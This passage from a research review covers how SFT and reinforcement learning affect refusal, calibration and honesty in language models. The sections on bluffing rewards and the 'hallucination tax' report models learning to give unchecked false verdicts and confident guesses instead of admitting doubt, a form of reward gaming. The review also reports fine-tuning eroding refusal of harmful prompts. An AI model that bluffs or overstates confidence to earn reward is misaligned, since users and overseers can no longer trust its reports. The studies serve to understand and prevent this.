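| SFT, in stages | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 | −23.1% |
| SFT, mixed data | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 | +7.4% |
| GRPO, in stages | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 | +24.9% |
| GRPO, mixed data | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 | +12.6% |

Most of the 23.1 per cent loss comes from logic. Training on logic came last, so no later stage can have overwritten it. SFT on science alone had cut the logic score to 10 per cent, which suggests that the earlier stages damaged logic performance and the logic stage did not repair it. SFT on mixed data improved every task, so the loss came from combining SFT with separate stages.

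Zhu and colleagues traced the difference to how training changed the parameters. SFT on a task produced a total change with an average length of 7.4, compared with about 0.03 for reinforcement learning. Changes from SFT on different tasks overlapped, with cosine similarities of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and some pairs pointed in opposite directions. For reinforcement learning, the cosine similarities averaged about 0.00001, roughly what two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions would give.

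Part of the explanation is that the advantages in a group add up to zero. Each answer has a direction in parameter space that makes it more likely. SFT moves the model in the example answer's direction. GRPO multiplies each sampled answer's direction by its advantage and averages the results, so any component that all the directions share cancels out.

An invented case with three parameters shows the effect. Suppose the directions for a right and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem are (5, 1, 0) and (5, −1, 0), with advantages of 1 and −1. The shared 5, which might reflect a common format, cancels, and the GRPO update is (0, 1, 0). If the directions for a coding problem are (−5, 0, 1) and (−5, 0, −1), its update is (0, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to the first. SFT on the right answers would instead use (5, 1, 0) and (−5, 0, 1), which have a cosine of −0.96.

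In GRPO, what remains after the cancellation is usually small because the model wrote all the answers itself and they resemble one another. SFT fits the model to text from another source, which takes larger changes when the model assigns that text low probability. Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the size of the average inner product between two tasks' gradients. The bound depends on gradient length in SFT, but only on the variation among a prompt's answers in GRPO.

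A small inner product does not rule out conflict, because two gradients can point in opposite directions and still have a small inner product if both are short. The argument for orthogonality also requires the differences among answers on one task to be independent of those on another. That is plausible for logic puzzles and code, but much less so if one goal rewards bold guesses and another rewards admitting doubt.

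Zhu and colleagues tested this in practice by training a separate copy of the model on each task and adding up the parameter changes. The merged model kept 94 per cent of the single-task models' performance with reinforcement learning, compared with 65 per cent with SFT. Results for a 7-billion-parameter model were similar. They also repeated the staged training on both model sizes, this time updating every parameter instead of only a small set of added ones. Across six benchmarks, SFT left the smaller model 8.3 points below its base version and the larger model 11.7 points below, while GRPO left them 10.2 and 7.5 points above.

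Both models come from the same family, and all the tasks involve reasoning, so the experiments do not test honesty or refusal. The two methods also used different training data, and the learning rate for SFT was about three times as high, which accounts for some of the difference in the size of the changes. Reinforcement learning can also harm other skills, as NVIDIA found when training on a single environment caused regressions.

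A cosine near zero for the whole model can also hide strong conflict in a few components if the others agree or are unaffected. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared training gradients with the direction that would undo a model's alignment training. Across all parameters, the cosines were around 0.006 even where there was a significant correlation. Within one part of the model, restricting the comparison to the 1,000 parameters that alignment had changed most raised the cosine from 0.029 to 0.119. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures conflict separately in each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text.

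### Erosion without gradient conflict

Avoiding the training data that conflicts most with safety can reduce the erosion of refusal without preventing it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 harmless examples. Before fine-tuning, the versions gave unsafe answers to between 0 and 6 per cent of harmful prompts. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples raised the rate to between 63 and 83 per cent. Fine-tuning on the examples that two published methods ranked as least conflicting still raised it to between 53 and 71 per cent. In one of the six comparisons, the low-conflict examples did more damage than the random ones.

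Guo and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the safety loss. In their measurements, refusal depended on a few directions in parameter space, and fine-tuning greatly increased the curvature of the loss along them near the model's output. Sharp curvature also weakens the protection from projection, which guarantees only to first order that a step orthogonal to the safety gradient won't raise the safety loss. The loss can still rise if it curves upward in the direction of the step.

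Training can erode a behaviour that the reward penalizes even when the updates for different goals are nearly orthogonal. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, an honest "I don't know" gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer, so reinforcement learning suppresses abstention even without a second goal.

Projection cannot protect a property that has no training objective, because there is no gradient for that property to project against. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* computes the missing gradients from small sets of examples of the abilities to be preserved, then projects the safety gradient off them. Ordinary safety training by SFT and then DPO cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 3.33 to 0.53 per cent. With projection, the model scored 3.03 per cent and resisted harmful requests just as well.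 In a timed SFT run, projection increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in 10,000 general examples instead took 4 hours 5 minutes.

The effect of projection depended on which data the protected gradient came from. In a version that used only DPO, the SimpleQA score was 1.57 per cent without projection, 1.94 per cent with a gradient from helpfulness data, and 3.17 per cent with one from truthfulness data. The gradients also had to be recent. With both kinds of data, recomputing them every five steps gave 3.35 per cent, but computing them only once at the start gave 1.50 per cent, no better than using no projection.

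## Calibration and the willingness to say "I don't know"

A model can warn users that it may be wrong by expressing low confidence or by declining to answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually rewards neither, so it encourages the model to guess when it is unsure.

### Measuring calibration

The invented figures below show how expected calibration error (ECE) works for 100 answers.

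| Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 20 points too confident |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | None |
| 40% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 20 points too cautious |

ECE depends on the size of each gap but not its direction, so here it is 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 14 points, usually written as 0.14.

A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that is 70 per cent confident in every answer and right 70 per cent of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence cannot be used to tell which answers are wrong.

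Two other measures expose this problem. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and the model in the example scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 when confidence carries no information, so the model in the example scores 0.5.

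Researchers can compute a model's confidence from its token probabilities or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The two values can differ, and users normally see only what the model writes.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model with a chance *q* of answering correctly scores *q* on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

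A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer earns −λ and abstaining still earns 0, the average reward for answering is *q* − λ(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* exceeds λ/(1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Average reward for a guess with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. A model that always guesses therefore outranks an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still rate an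 abstention below an answer containing false statements.

Benchmarks influence training indirectly, because developers choose training methods partly by their benchmark scores. RLVR often uses the same scoring rule more directly, as part of the reward, as in Olmo 3's mathematics training.

Pretraining does not have this bias. A model that is systematically overconfident about the next token could lower its loss by spreading its probability more widely, so training tends to remove the overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues use a version of this argument to explain why pretrained models are often well calibrated. In the best-known early example, OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

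### The hallucination tax

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how a right-or-wrong reward affects abstention. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm that estimates advantages with a second model instead of comparing answers within a group. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

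They then gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions. UMWP contains mathematical word problems, and SelfAware contains factual questions such as where all aliens live. Song and colleagues built the third set, SUM, by having OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems, for example by deleting a necessary number or making a condition ambiguous.

The models' abstention rates were already low before training, averaging between 0 and about 20 per cent, and most were close to zero afterwards. On UMWP, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30 to 8 per cent. The relative loss was large, but the low starting rates limited the absolute loss.

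Song and colleagues repeated the training but replaced 10 per cent of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Each cell in the table shows two percentages, the first from ordinary training and the second from training with the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Abstention, UMWP | Abstention, SelfAware | Abstention, SUM | Average accuracy on five answerable tests |
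|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 33.8 → 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 49.4 → 47.2 |

The three larger models abstained far more than they had before any training. The smallest model hardly changed on the mathematical questions, although its abstention rate reached about 90 per cent when unanswerable problems made up 30 per cent of the data. Replacing only 1 per cent of the data with unanswerable problems had little effect on any model.

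Accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points on average. The largest drops, of up to 10 points, came on a test with only 40 problems. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more. At 50 per cent, accuracy fell from about 55 to 45 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from about 36 to 25 per cent for the Llama model. Flawed data may explain some of the decline, since a manual check found that about 13 per cent of o3-mini's alterations failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem.

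The improvement on SelfAware is striking because the models had trained only on mathematics. However, all five tests of answerable questions covered mathematics or closely related problems, so the experiment cannot show whether the models also began to decline factual questions they could have answered.

The new reward still gives "I don't know" a 0 on an answerable problem, the same as a wrong answer, so a model still earns more on average by guessing when it recognizes that a problem is sound but too hard for it. This kind of training teaches a model to detect defective questions, but a defective question is only one reason to abstain.

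### Confidence after RLVR

A model that no longer abstains could still indicate uncertainty through lower confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked confidence while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same collection of competition problems. On AIME 2024, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the standard deviation fell from about 0.08 to 0.03, so nearly all its answers had similarly high confidence.

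Accuracy on that test also rose, from 27.5 to 42.5 per cent, so the higher confidence does not by itself mean that calibration got worse. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Its overconfidence column covers only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy.

| Source of confidence | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
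| Token probabilities | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated number | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated number | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues measured the model's confidence in two ways, by using its token probabilities and by asking it for a number. Expected calibration error (ECE) improved on both measures. Overconfidence rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell on both, and for stated confidence it ended close to the 0.5 of a random guess. This was the most consistent loss, and it would not have been visible from ECE alone.

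Ma and colleagues offer two theoretical explanations. One is that a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response. The reward doesn't require this collapse, because a model that divided its probability among several correct responses would earn just as much.

Their other explanation is that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict. If confident answers are more often right, an update that makes right answers more likely also raises average confidence, while an update that improves calibration in an overconfident model lowers it. But the proof holds the accuracy target fixed when it computes the calibration gradient, so it leaves out the possibility that accuracy rises to match confidence. That rise in accuracy is probably why ECE improved in the experiment.

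### How much of the loss comes from measurement

Some of the reported costs of RLVR may come from how researchers measured them or from an earlier stage of training. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, though they mainly argue that evaluations overstate RLVR's benefits and obscure its costs.

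Training can raise a model's accuracy while also increasing the number of wrong answers it gives. In a hypothetical case, a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right. After training, it answers all 100 and gets 53 right. Its accuracy over all the questions has risen by 8 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers has risen from 15 to 47.

To separate these effects, Tu and colleagues counted the factual questions each model left unanswered, then compared accuracy and ECE on the questions that every model in a group attempted. The counts are comparable only within a group, because the question sets differed between groups.

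| Group | Model | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| | After reasoning SFT | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| | Reasoning model with RL | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| | After reasoning SFT | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| | Reasoning model with RL | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
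| DeepSeek | V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| | R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

In both Qwen groups, abstention had already collapsed in the model that received only SFT on worked reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning were hardly different. Blaming RLVR for the whole loss would be a mistake here. Calibration did not move in one direction either, since ECE was higher after reasoning SFT but much lower in DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3. (R1's training also included SFT, so the DeepSeek comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning.)

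The objection explains less of the hallucination tax. Song and colleagues tested the same models on the same questions before and after reinforcement learning, with no reasoning SFT in between, so the fall in abstention came from that training. But their method may have exaggerated the fall. It counted a response as an abstention only if the required answer box contained the exact words "I don't know", so a response that explained why the problem had no solution but left out those words would have failed. Part of the recovery after training on unanswerable problems may also come from models learning the expected phrase.

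The evidence that RLVR harms calibration is weaker. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, overconfidence rose or fell depending on the source of confidence, and ECE improved. The fall in AUROC is still evidence of harm, but it comes from one model.

Memorized test questions could also hide a loss of calibration, because an average that includes familiar problems can make a model look better calibrated than it would be on new ones. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80 per cent of each problem's text and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer for 58 per cent of problems in MATH-500, an older benchmark, but for none in AIME 2025, which suggests that it had seen many of the older problems in training. After GRPO, the Qwen3-8B model from Ma and colleagues had an ECE, based on token probabilities, of 0.054 on MATH-500 and 0.469 on AIME 2025. The newer problems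 are also much harder, which may explain most of the difference.

### Calibration in recent commercial models

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

Independent tests fill some of the gap. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

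| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Someone who guessed at random and always gave a confidence of 25 per cent would have a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The best models were about as good as the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question, so post-training does not always leave a model overconfident.

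More reasoning did not harm calibration in this test. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, and was 0.121 with high effort. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, which favors stronger models. The benchmark also compares finished models, so it cannot show whether any stage of training improved or damaged calibration.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

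A developer who wants calibrated answers can ask the model to state a confidence *c* and include it in the reward. A method called RLCR does this with the Brier score:

reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90 per cent confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with 90 per cent confidence and −0.01 with 10 per cent. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its average reward is highest when it states *c* = *q*, and that reward is *q*². Accurate reporting is therefore the best policy, and a better answer still earns more.

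Without the first *y* in the formula, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration, and warns that training for calibration alone can reduce accuracy.

Estimates of how much RLCR reduces accuracy vary. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, it cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.372 under GRPO to 0.139, while average accuracy fell from 57.4 to 56.5 per cent. Accuracy fell more on some benchmarks, from 40.0 to 32.8 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 32.0 to 26.7 per cent on one coding test. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a smaller effect. Compared with ordinary RLVR, RLCR lowered accuracy from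 58.2 to 57.4 per cent in a 4-billion-parameter model and left it nearly unchanged in a 30-billion-parameter one, at 64.2 per cent compared with 64.0.

A model may also start out stating nearly the same high confidence every time. Reinforcement learning can compare only the confidence levels that the model produces, so this lack of variation provides little training signal. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first adds a supervised fine-tuning stage to spread out the stated values, and reports better calibration across 16 benchmarks. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence expressed during the reasoning as well as in the final answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads confidence directly from the model instead of from sampled text, so ordinary gradient descent can train the readout. It reports that accuracy and calibration improved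 together in mathematics and coding.

### Separating reasoning from confidence

Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO, rewards different parts of the response separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer first, and then its confidence. The advantage for correctness applies only to the reasoning and answer, and the advantage for calibration applies only to the confidence.

The confidence target combines whether an answer was right with the fraction of answers in its group that were right. If two of eight answers are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.625 for a right answer and 0.125 for a wrong one. The group's accuracy is a steadier measure of how hard the question is, while the individual result helps the model distinguish good answers from bad ones.

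DCPO reached an average accuracy of 60.8 per cent with an ECE of 0.128, matching GRPO's accuracy with slightly better calibration than RLCR. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent and ECE rose to 0.258. Both parts of the response still depend on the same parameters, so separating the rewards reduces interference without ruling it out. The model also still gives an answer even if it reports 10 per cent confidence, so someone else has to decide what to do with doubtful answers.

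The training method in *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) needs no separate calibration reward. Before scoring an answer, it asks the model to predict whether the answer will succeed, then gives extra weight to answers whose outcome the model mispredicted. On science questions, the share of predicted successes that failed fell from 76.8 to 20.9 per cent during training with the best of three weights. With the unmodified training method, it fell from 75.3 to 34.2 per cent, which again suggests that rising accuracy can reduce overconfidence without a calibration reward. Giving extra weight to every failure, predicted or not, brought the rate down to 25.0 per cent, so the predictions account for only part of the benefit.

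### Training a model to follow a confidence target

The remaining approach trains the decision to abstain. A fixed penalty λ produces a single level of caution, but a medical service and a trivia game need different ones. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question. For a threshold *p*, a wrong answer costs *p*/(1 − *p*), so answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds *p*. (One of their examples pairs a 75 per cent threshold with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

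An earlier attempt to train one model on many thresholds failed because the model behaved the same way at all of them. He et al. trace this largely to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which hides the difference between a small and a large gap in reward. In a group split evenly between wrong answers and abstentions, the advantages are the same whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The penalty's size affects them only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which were rare.

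Their method, RLEC, therefore omits the division. Without it, the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100 per cent, and a few examples can dominate the update. RLEC therefore gradually scales down the rewards for high thresholds during training. By the end, a right answer receives a reward of 1 − *p* and a wrong one receives −*p*, which leaves the break-even point unchanged.

He and colleagues averaged the results of a 4-billion-parameter model over eight benchmarks. When they raised the target from 10 to 90 per cent, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 per cent. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the highest target. The loss of ability was small. With the target at zero, where the model is meant to answer everything, accuracy was 57.4 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent after ordinary RLVR. For the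 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64.1 and 64.0 per cent.

A model can learn to say "I don't know" more often without getting better at recognizing when it doesn't know. RLEC, for example, worked poorly on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the larger model fell short of its accuracy targets by an average of 37 points, about the same as after ordinary RLVR. Its overall score improved because it abstained more often, but the answers it gave were not much more reliable.

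All these methods also require a way to check whether the model's answer is right. Without one, training may teach the model to answer confidently when it doesn't know.

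## When a reward teaches a model to bluff

A program can check some claims in only one direction. One failing input proves that a function is faulty, but no number of passed tests proves that it is correct. A system that rewards a model for judging code may therefore check the verdict "buggy" but accept "correct" without checking. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov worked out when such a reward trains a model to give the unchecked verdict even where it is wrong.

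### The threshold

Suppose a model judges whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "correct", it earns *b* without a check. If it answers "buggy", it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. It then earns *r* if the counterexample works and 0 if it doesn't.

When a function is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. Answering "buggy" and giving a counterexample is an honest attempt, which earns *pr* on average if the model's counterexamples work with probability *p*.

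If *k* of the *n* answers in a GRPO group are bluffs and the rest are attempts, the expected advantages are

bluff: (*n* − *k*)/*n* × (*b* − *pr*)

attempt: *k*/*n* × (*pr* − *b*)

The mix of answers changes the size of these advantages but not their signs. Training favours attempts when the payoff ratio, *pr*/*b*, is above 1, and bluffs when it is below 1. The same comparison applies when a model is rewarded for abstaining, with "I don't know" as the answer that guarantees a reward.

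If *p* = 0.77, *b* = 1 and *r* = 1.2, the expected reward is 0.924 for an attempt and 1 for a bluff. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts, each bluff then has an expected advantage of 0.038 and each attempt −0.038. Raising *r* to 1.4 increases an attempt's expected reward to 1.078 and its expected advantage to 0.039. The break-even point is *r* = 1/0.77, or about 1.30, so a small change in *r* can reverse the direction of training.

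### The pull from correct functions

The comparison leaves out the functions that really are correct. Training rightly reinforces "correct" on those, but an update that makes this verdict more likely on good functions also makes it more likely on buggy ones. To allow for this, Bottman and Oblomkov derived a stricter condition for a training step to make the model more honest:

*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + κ, where κ = *s* × [*W*(correct) × *c*] / [*W*(buggy) × *b*]

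The two *W* terms measure how much the model's verdicts on the same function vary. If the model calls a function buggy with probability *h*, that function adds *h*(1 − *h*) to the total for its class. A function with evenly split verdicts adds 0.25, and one that gets the same verdict 99 per cent of the time adds about 0.01, because its groups rarely contain both verdicts. The success rate *p̃* uses the same weights, so it mostly reflects buggy functions whose verdicts still vary.

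The term *c* is how much more reward the right verdict gets than the wrong one on correct functions, and it equals *b* in this example. The coupling *s* measures how far an update on a correct function moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy function. It is 0 if the two classes are independent and 1 if the model treats them alike.

For one coding model, the ratio of the *W* terms was 1.04 before training and *s* was 0.89, so κ was 0.92. The payoff ratio, expressed in terms of the ordinary success rate *p*, would have to exceed about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step.

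The coupling is strong because the model gives the same type of verdict on buggy and correct functions. In both coding models, the gradients that control this verdict had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two classes. Zhu and colleagues found cosine similarities near zero between reinforcement-learning updates for different reasoning tasks, but that offers little reassurance about two goals that depend on the same answer.

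### Testing the threshold

Most of the experiments used logic puzzles written in Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules. Each puzzle asks whether a goal follows from the facts. A model can answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. A program can check both answers, but Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately gave a reward of *b* for "derivable" without a valid proof, to imitate the unchecked answer "correct" in code. They used puzzles with proofs two or three levels deep.

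The code experiments used short Python functions, half of them with a bug introduced in one place. A third task used grade-school math problems, with "I don't know" as the sure option. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. Before some puzzle runs, the researchers raised *p* by "sharpening" the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded only verified answers.

They counted a run as surviving if the model gave the honest verdict on at least 60 per cent of test items where the bluff would be wrong, and as collapsed if it did so on 20 per cent or less. In mathematics, giving the honest verdict meant attempting an answer. The table shows the nearest payoff ratios at which every run with checked pay collapsed and at which every one survived, with *p* measured before training.

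| Task and model | *p* | Every run collapsed | Every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Two-level puzzles, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Three-level puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Three-level puzzles, sharpened | 0.77 | – | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

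No run with a payoff ratio above 1 ended in collapse. One comparison on three-level puzzles kept the rewards fixed, with *r*/*b* at 1.39, and changed only the starting model. The original model had a payoff ratio of 0.92 and collapsed in all three runs, while the sharpened model had a ratio of 1.07 and collapsed in none of its three.

The exact thresholds are less certain. Many of the table's entries rest on one run, and the code experiments leave a wide gap between collapse and survival. The researchers also omitted GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, and including it would move the threshold. With *b* = 1 and *r* = 1.1, a successful attempt earns only 0.1 more than a bluff, while a failed one earns 1 less. After the division, that gain of 0.1 can count as much as the loss of 1. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that this would lower the threshold on two-level puzzles to a payoff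 ratio of 0.77, but they did not train a model to test it.

### The race between improving and giving up

In some runs, honesty survived at a ratio slightly below 1 because *p* rose during training. Attempts become rarer below this threshold, but a checker rewards only valid ones, so the remaining attempts improve. If they improve enough before they disappear, honesty can recover.

To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with random rewards. An attempt received *r* with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not it was valid. The expected reward was initially the same as with the checker, but improving did not increase it.

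| Puzzles | Starting payoff ratio | Final honesty, checked pay | Final honesty, random pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level | 0.95 | 68–85% (4 runs) | 0–1% (4 runs) |
| Two-level | 0.93 | 35% and 76% (2 runs) | 0% (1 run) |
| Three-level | 0.92 | 20–47% (3 runs) | 0–0.2% (3 runs) |

At a ratio of 0.95, the model needed a success rate of about 81 per cent to make attempts worthwhile. Checked training raised its success rate from 77 to 86 or 87 per cent. Nearly all of the gain was real improvement. By the end, attempts in training were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's, and only about 1 of those points came from attempting easier puzzles.

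Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) explain more generally why random rewards fail in *Rate or Fate?*. In their analysis, a noisy checker only slows learning if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts both equally often, as a random reward does, training doesn't tend to make answers more accurate. If it accepts wrong answers more often, wrong answers come to dominate.

Near the threshold, the outcome depends partly on chance. The two checked runs at 0.93 looked alike for 30 steps, but only one survived. Bottman and Oblomkov built a simulation of the race from their theory and fitted it to runs at other payoff ratios. Before the three-level runs at 0.92 had finished, they recorded the simulation's prediction that each checked run had a 4 to 13 per cent chance of surviving, and none of the three survived.

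A collapse is hard to reverse because the training signal weakens as one option takes over. When only 1 per cent of answers are attempts, the signal is about 25 times weaker than at an even split. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found the same problem when the sure option was a safe fallback meant for selective use. When the fallback earned half as much reward as success, a standard method trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play Minesweeper so cautiously that it never completed a board. A model trained with their own method, which keeps a strong gradient even when success is rare, completed 77.4 per cent of boards, compared with 67.4 per cent for a model trained without a reward for the fallback.

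### The early dip

When the payoff ratio is above 1, honesty can fall at first and then recover. Early in training, many verdicts on correct items are unsettled, so κ is large and pushes the model towards bluffing. As those verdicts settle, κ shrinks and honesty depends mainly on the simple threshold.

On two-level puzzles at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99 per cent to between 84 and 94 per cent, then recovered to between 94 and 98 per cent. The theory's step-by-step condition implied that the recovery would begin between steps 11 and 18, but honesty kept falling until steps 29 to 34. Part of the delay came from the optimizer, which averages recent gradients, so the early gradients that lowered honesty kept affecting later updates.

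The dip was much deeper on code. The table shows the percentage of buggy functions that Qwen2.5-Coder called buggy at ratios just below and above 1.

| Payoff ratio | Start | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 66 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 66 | 26 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 39 |

A developer watching only this score could not have told the two runs apart for 60 steps. A run can recover from zero because the test uses the model's most likely answer, while training also samples other answers and can still reinforce an occasional attempt.

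When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the same model at 1.25 on buggy functions alone, κ was zero and the dip disappeared. By step 10, the model labelled 92 per cent of buggy functions as buggy, but by step 30 it also labelled every correct function as buggy. Training on correct functions had caused the dip, but it had also kept the model from giving every function the same label.

### The ceiling

Too high a reward for "buggy" causes the same problem even when correct functions stay in the training data, because training on buggy functions also makes the model more likely to call correct ones "buggy". Bottman and Oblomkov used the couplings before training to predict that this effect would outweigh the opposing effect of training on correct functions at a payoff ratio of about 2.2. The table shows the percentage of functions that each model judged correctly after 100 steps, or after 200 for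 Phi at 1.25.

| Payoff ratio | Qwen, buggy | Qwen, correct | Phi, buggy | Phi, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 | 80 | 65 | 74 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 | 97 | 49 | 94 |
| 2 | 74 | 79 | 66 | 78 |
| 3 | 93 | 45 | 87 | 52 |

At a ratio of 3, both models caught more bugs but wrongly called about half of the correct functions buggy. On a test set with equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, Qwen's overall accuracy was 73 per cent before training, 76.5 per cent at a ratio of 2 and 69 per cent at a ratio of 3. The extra reward mostly made the model more likely to say "buggy", rather than better at distinguishing buggy functions from correct ones.

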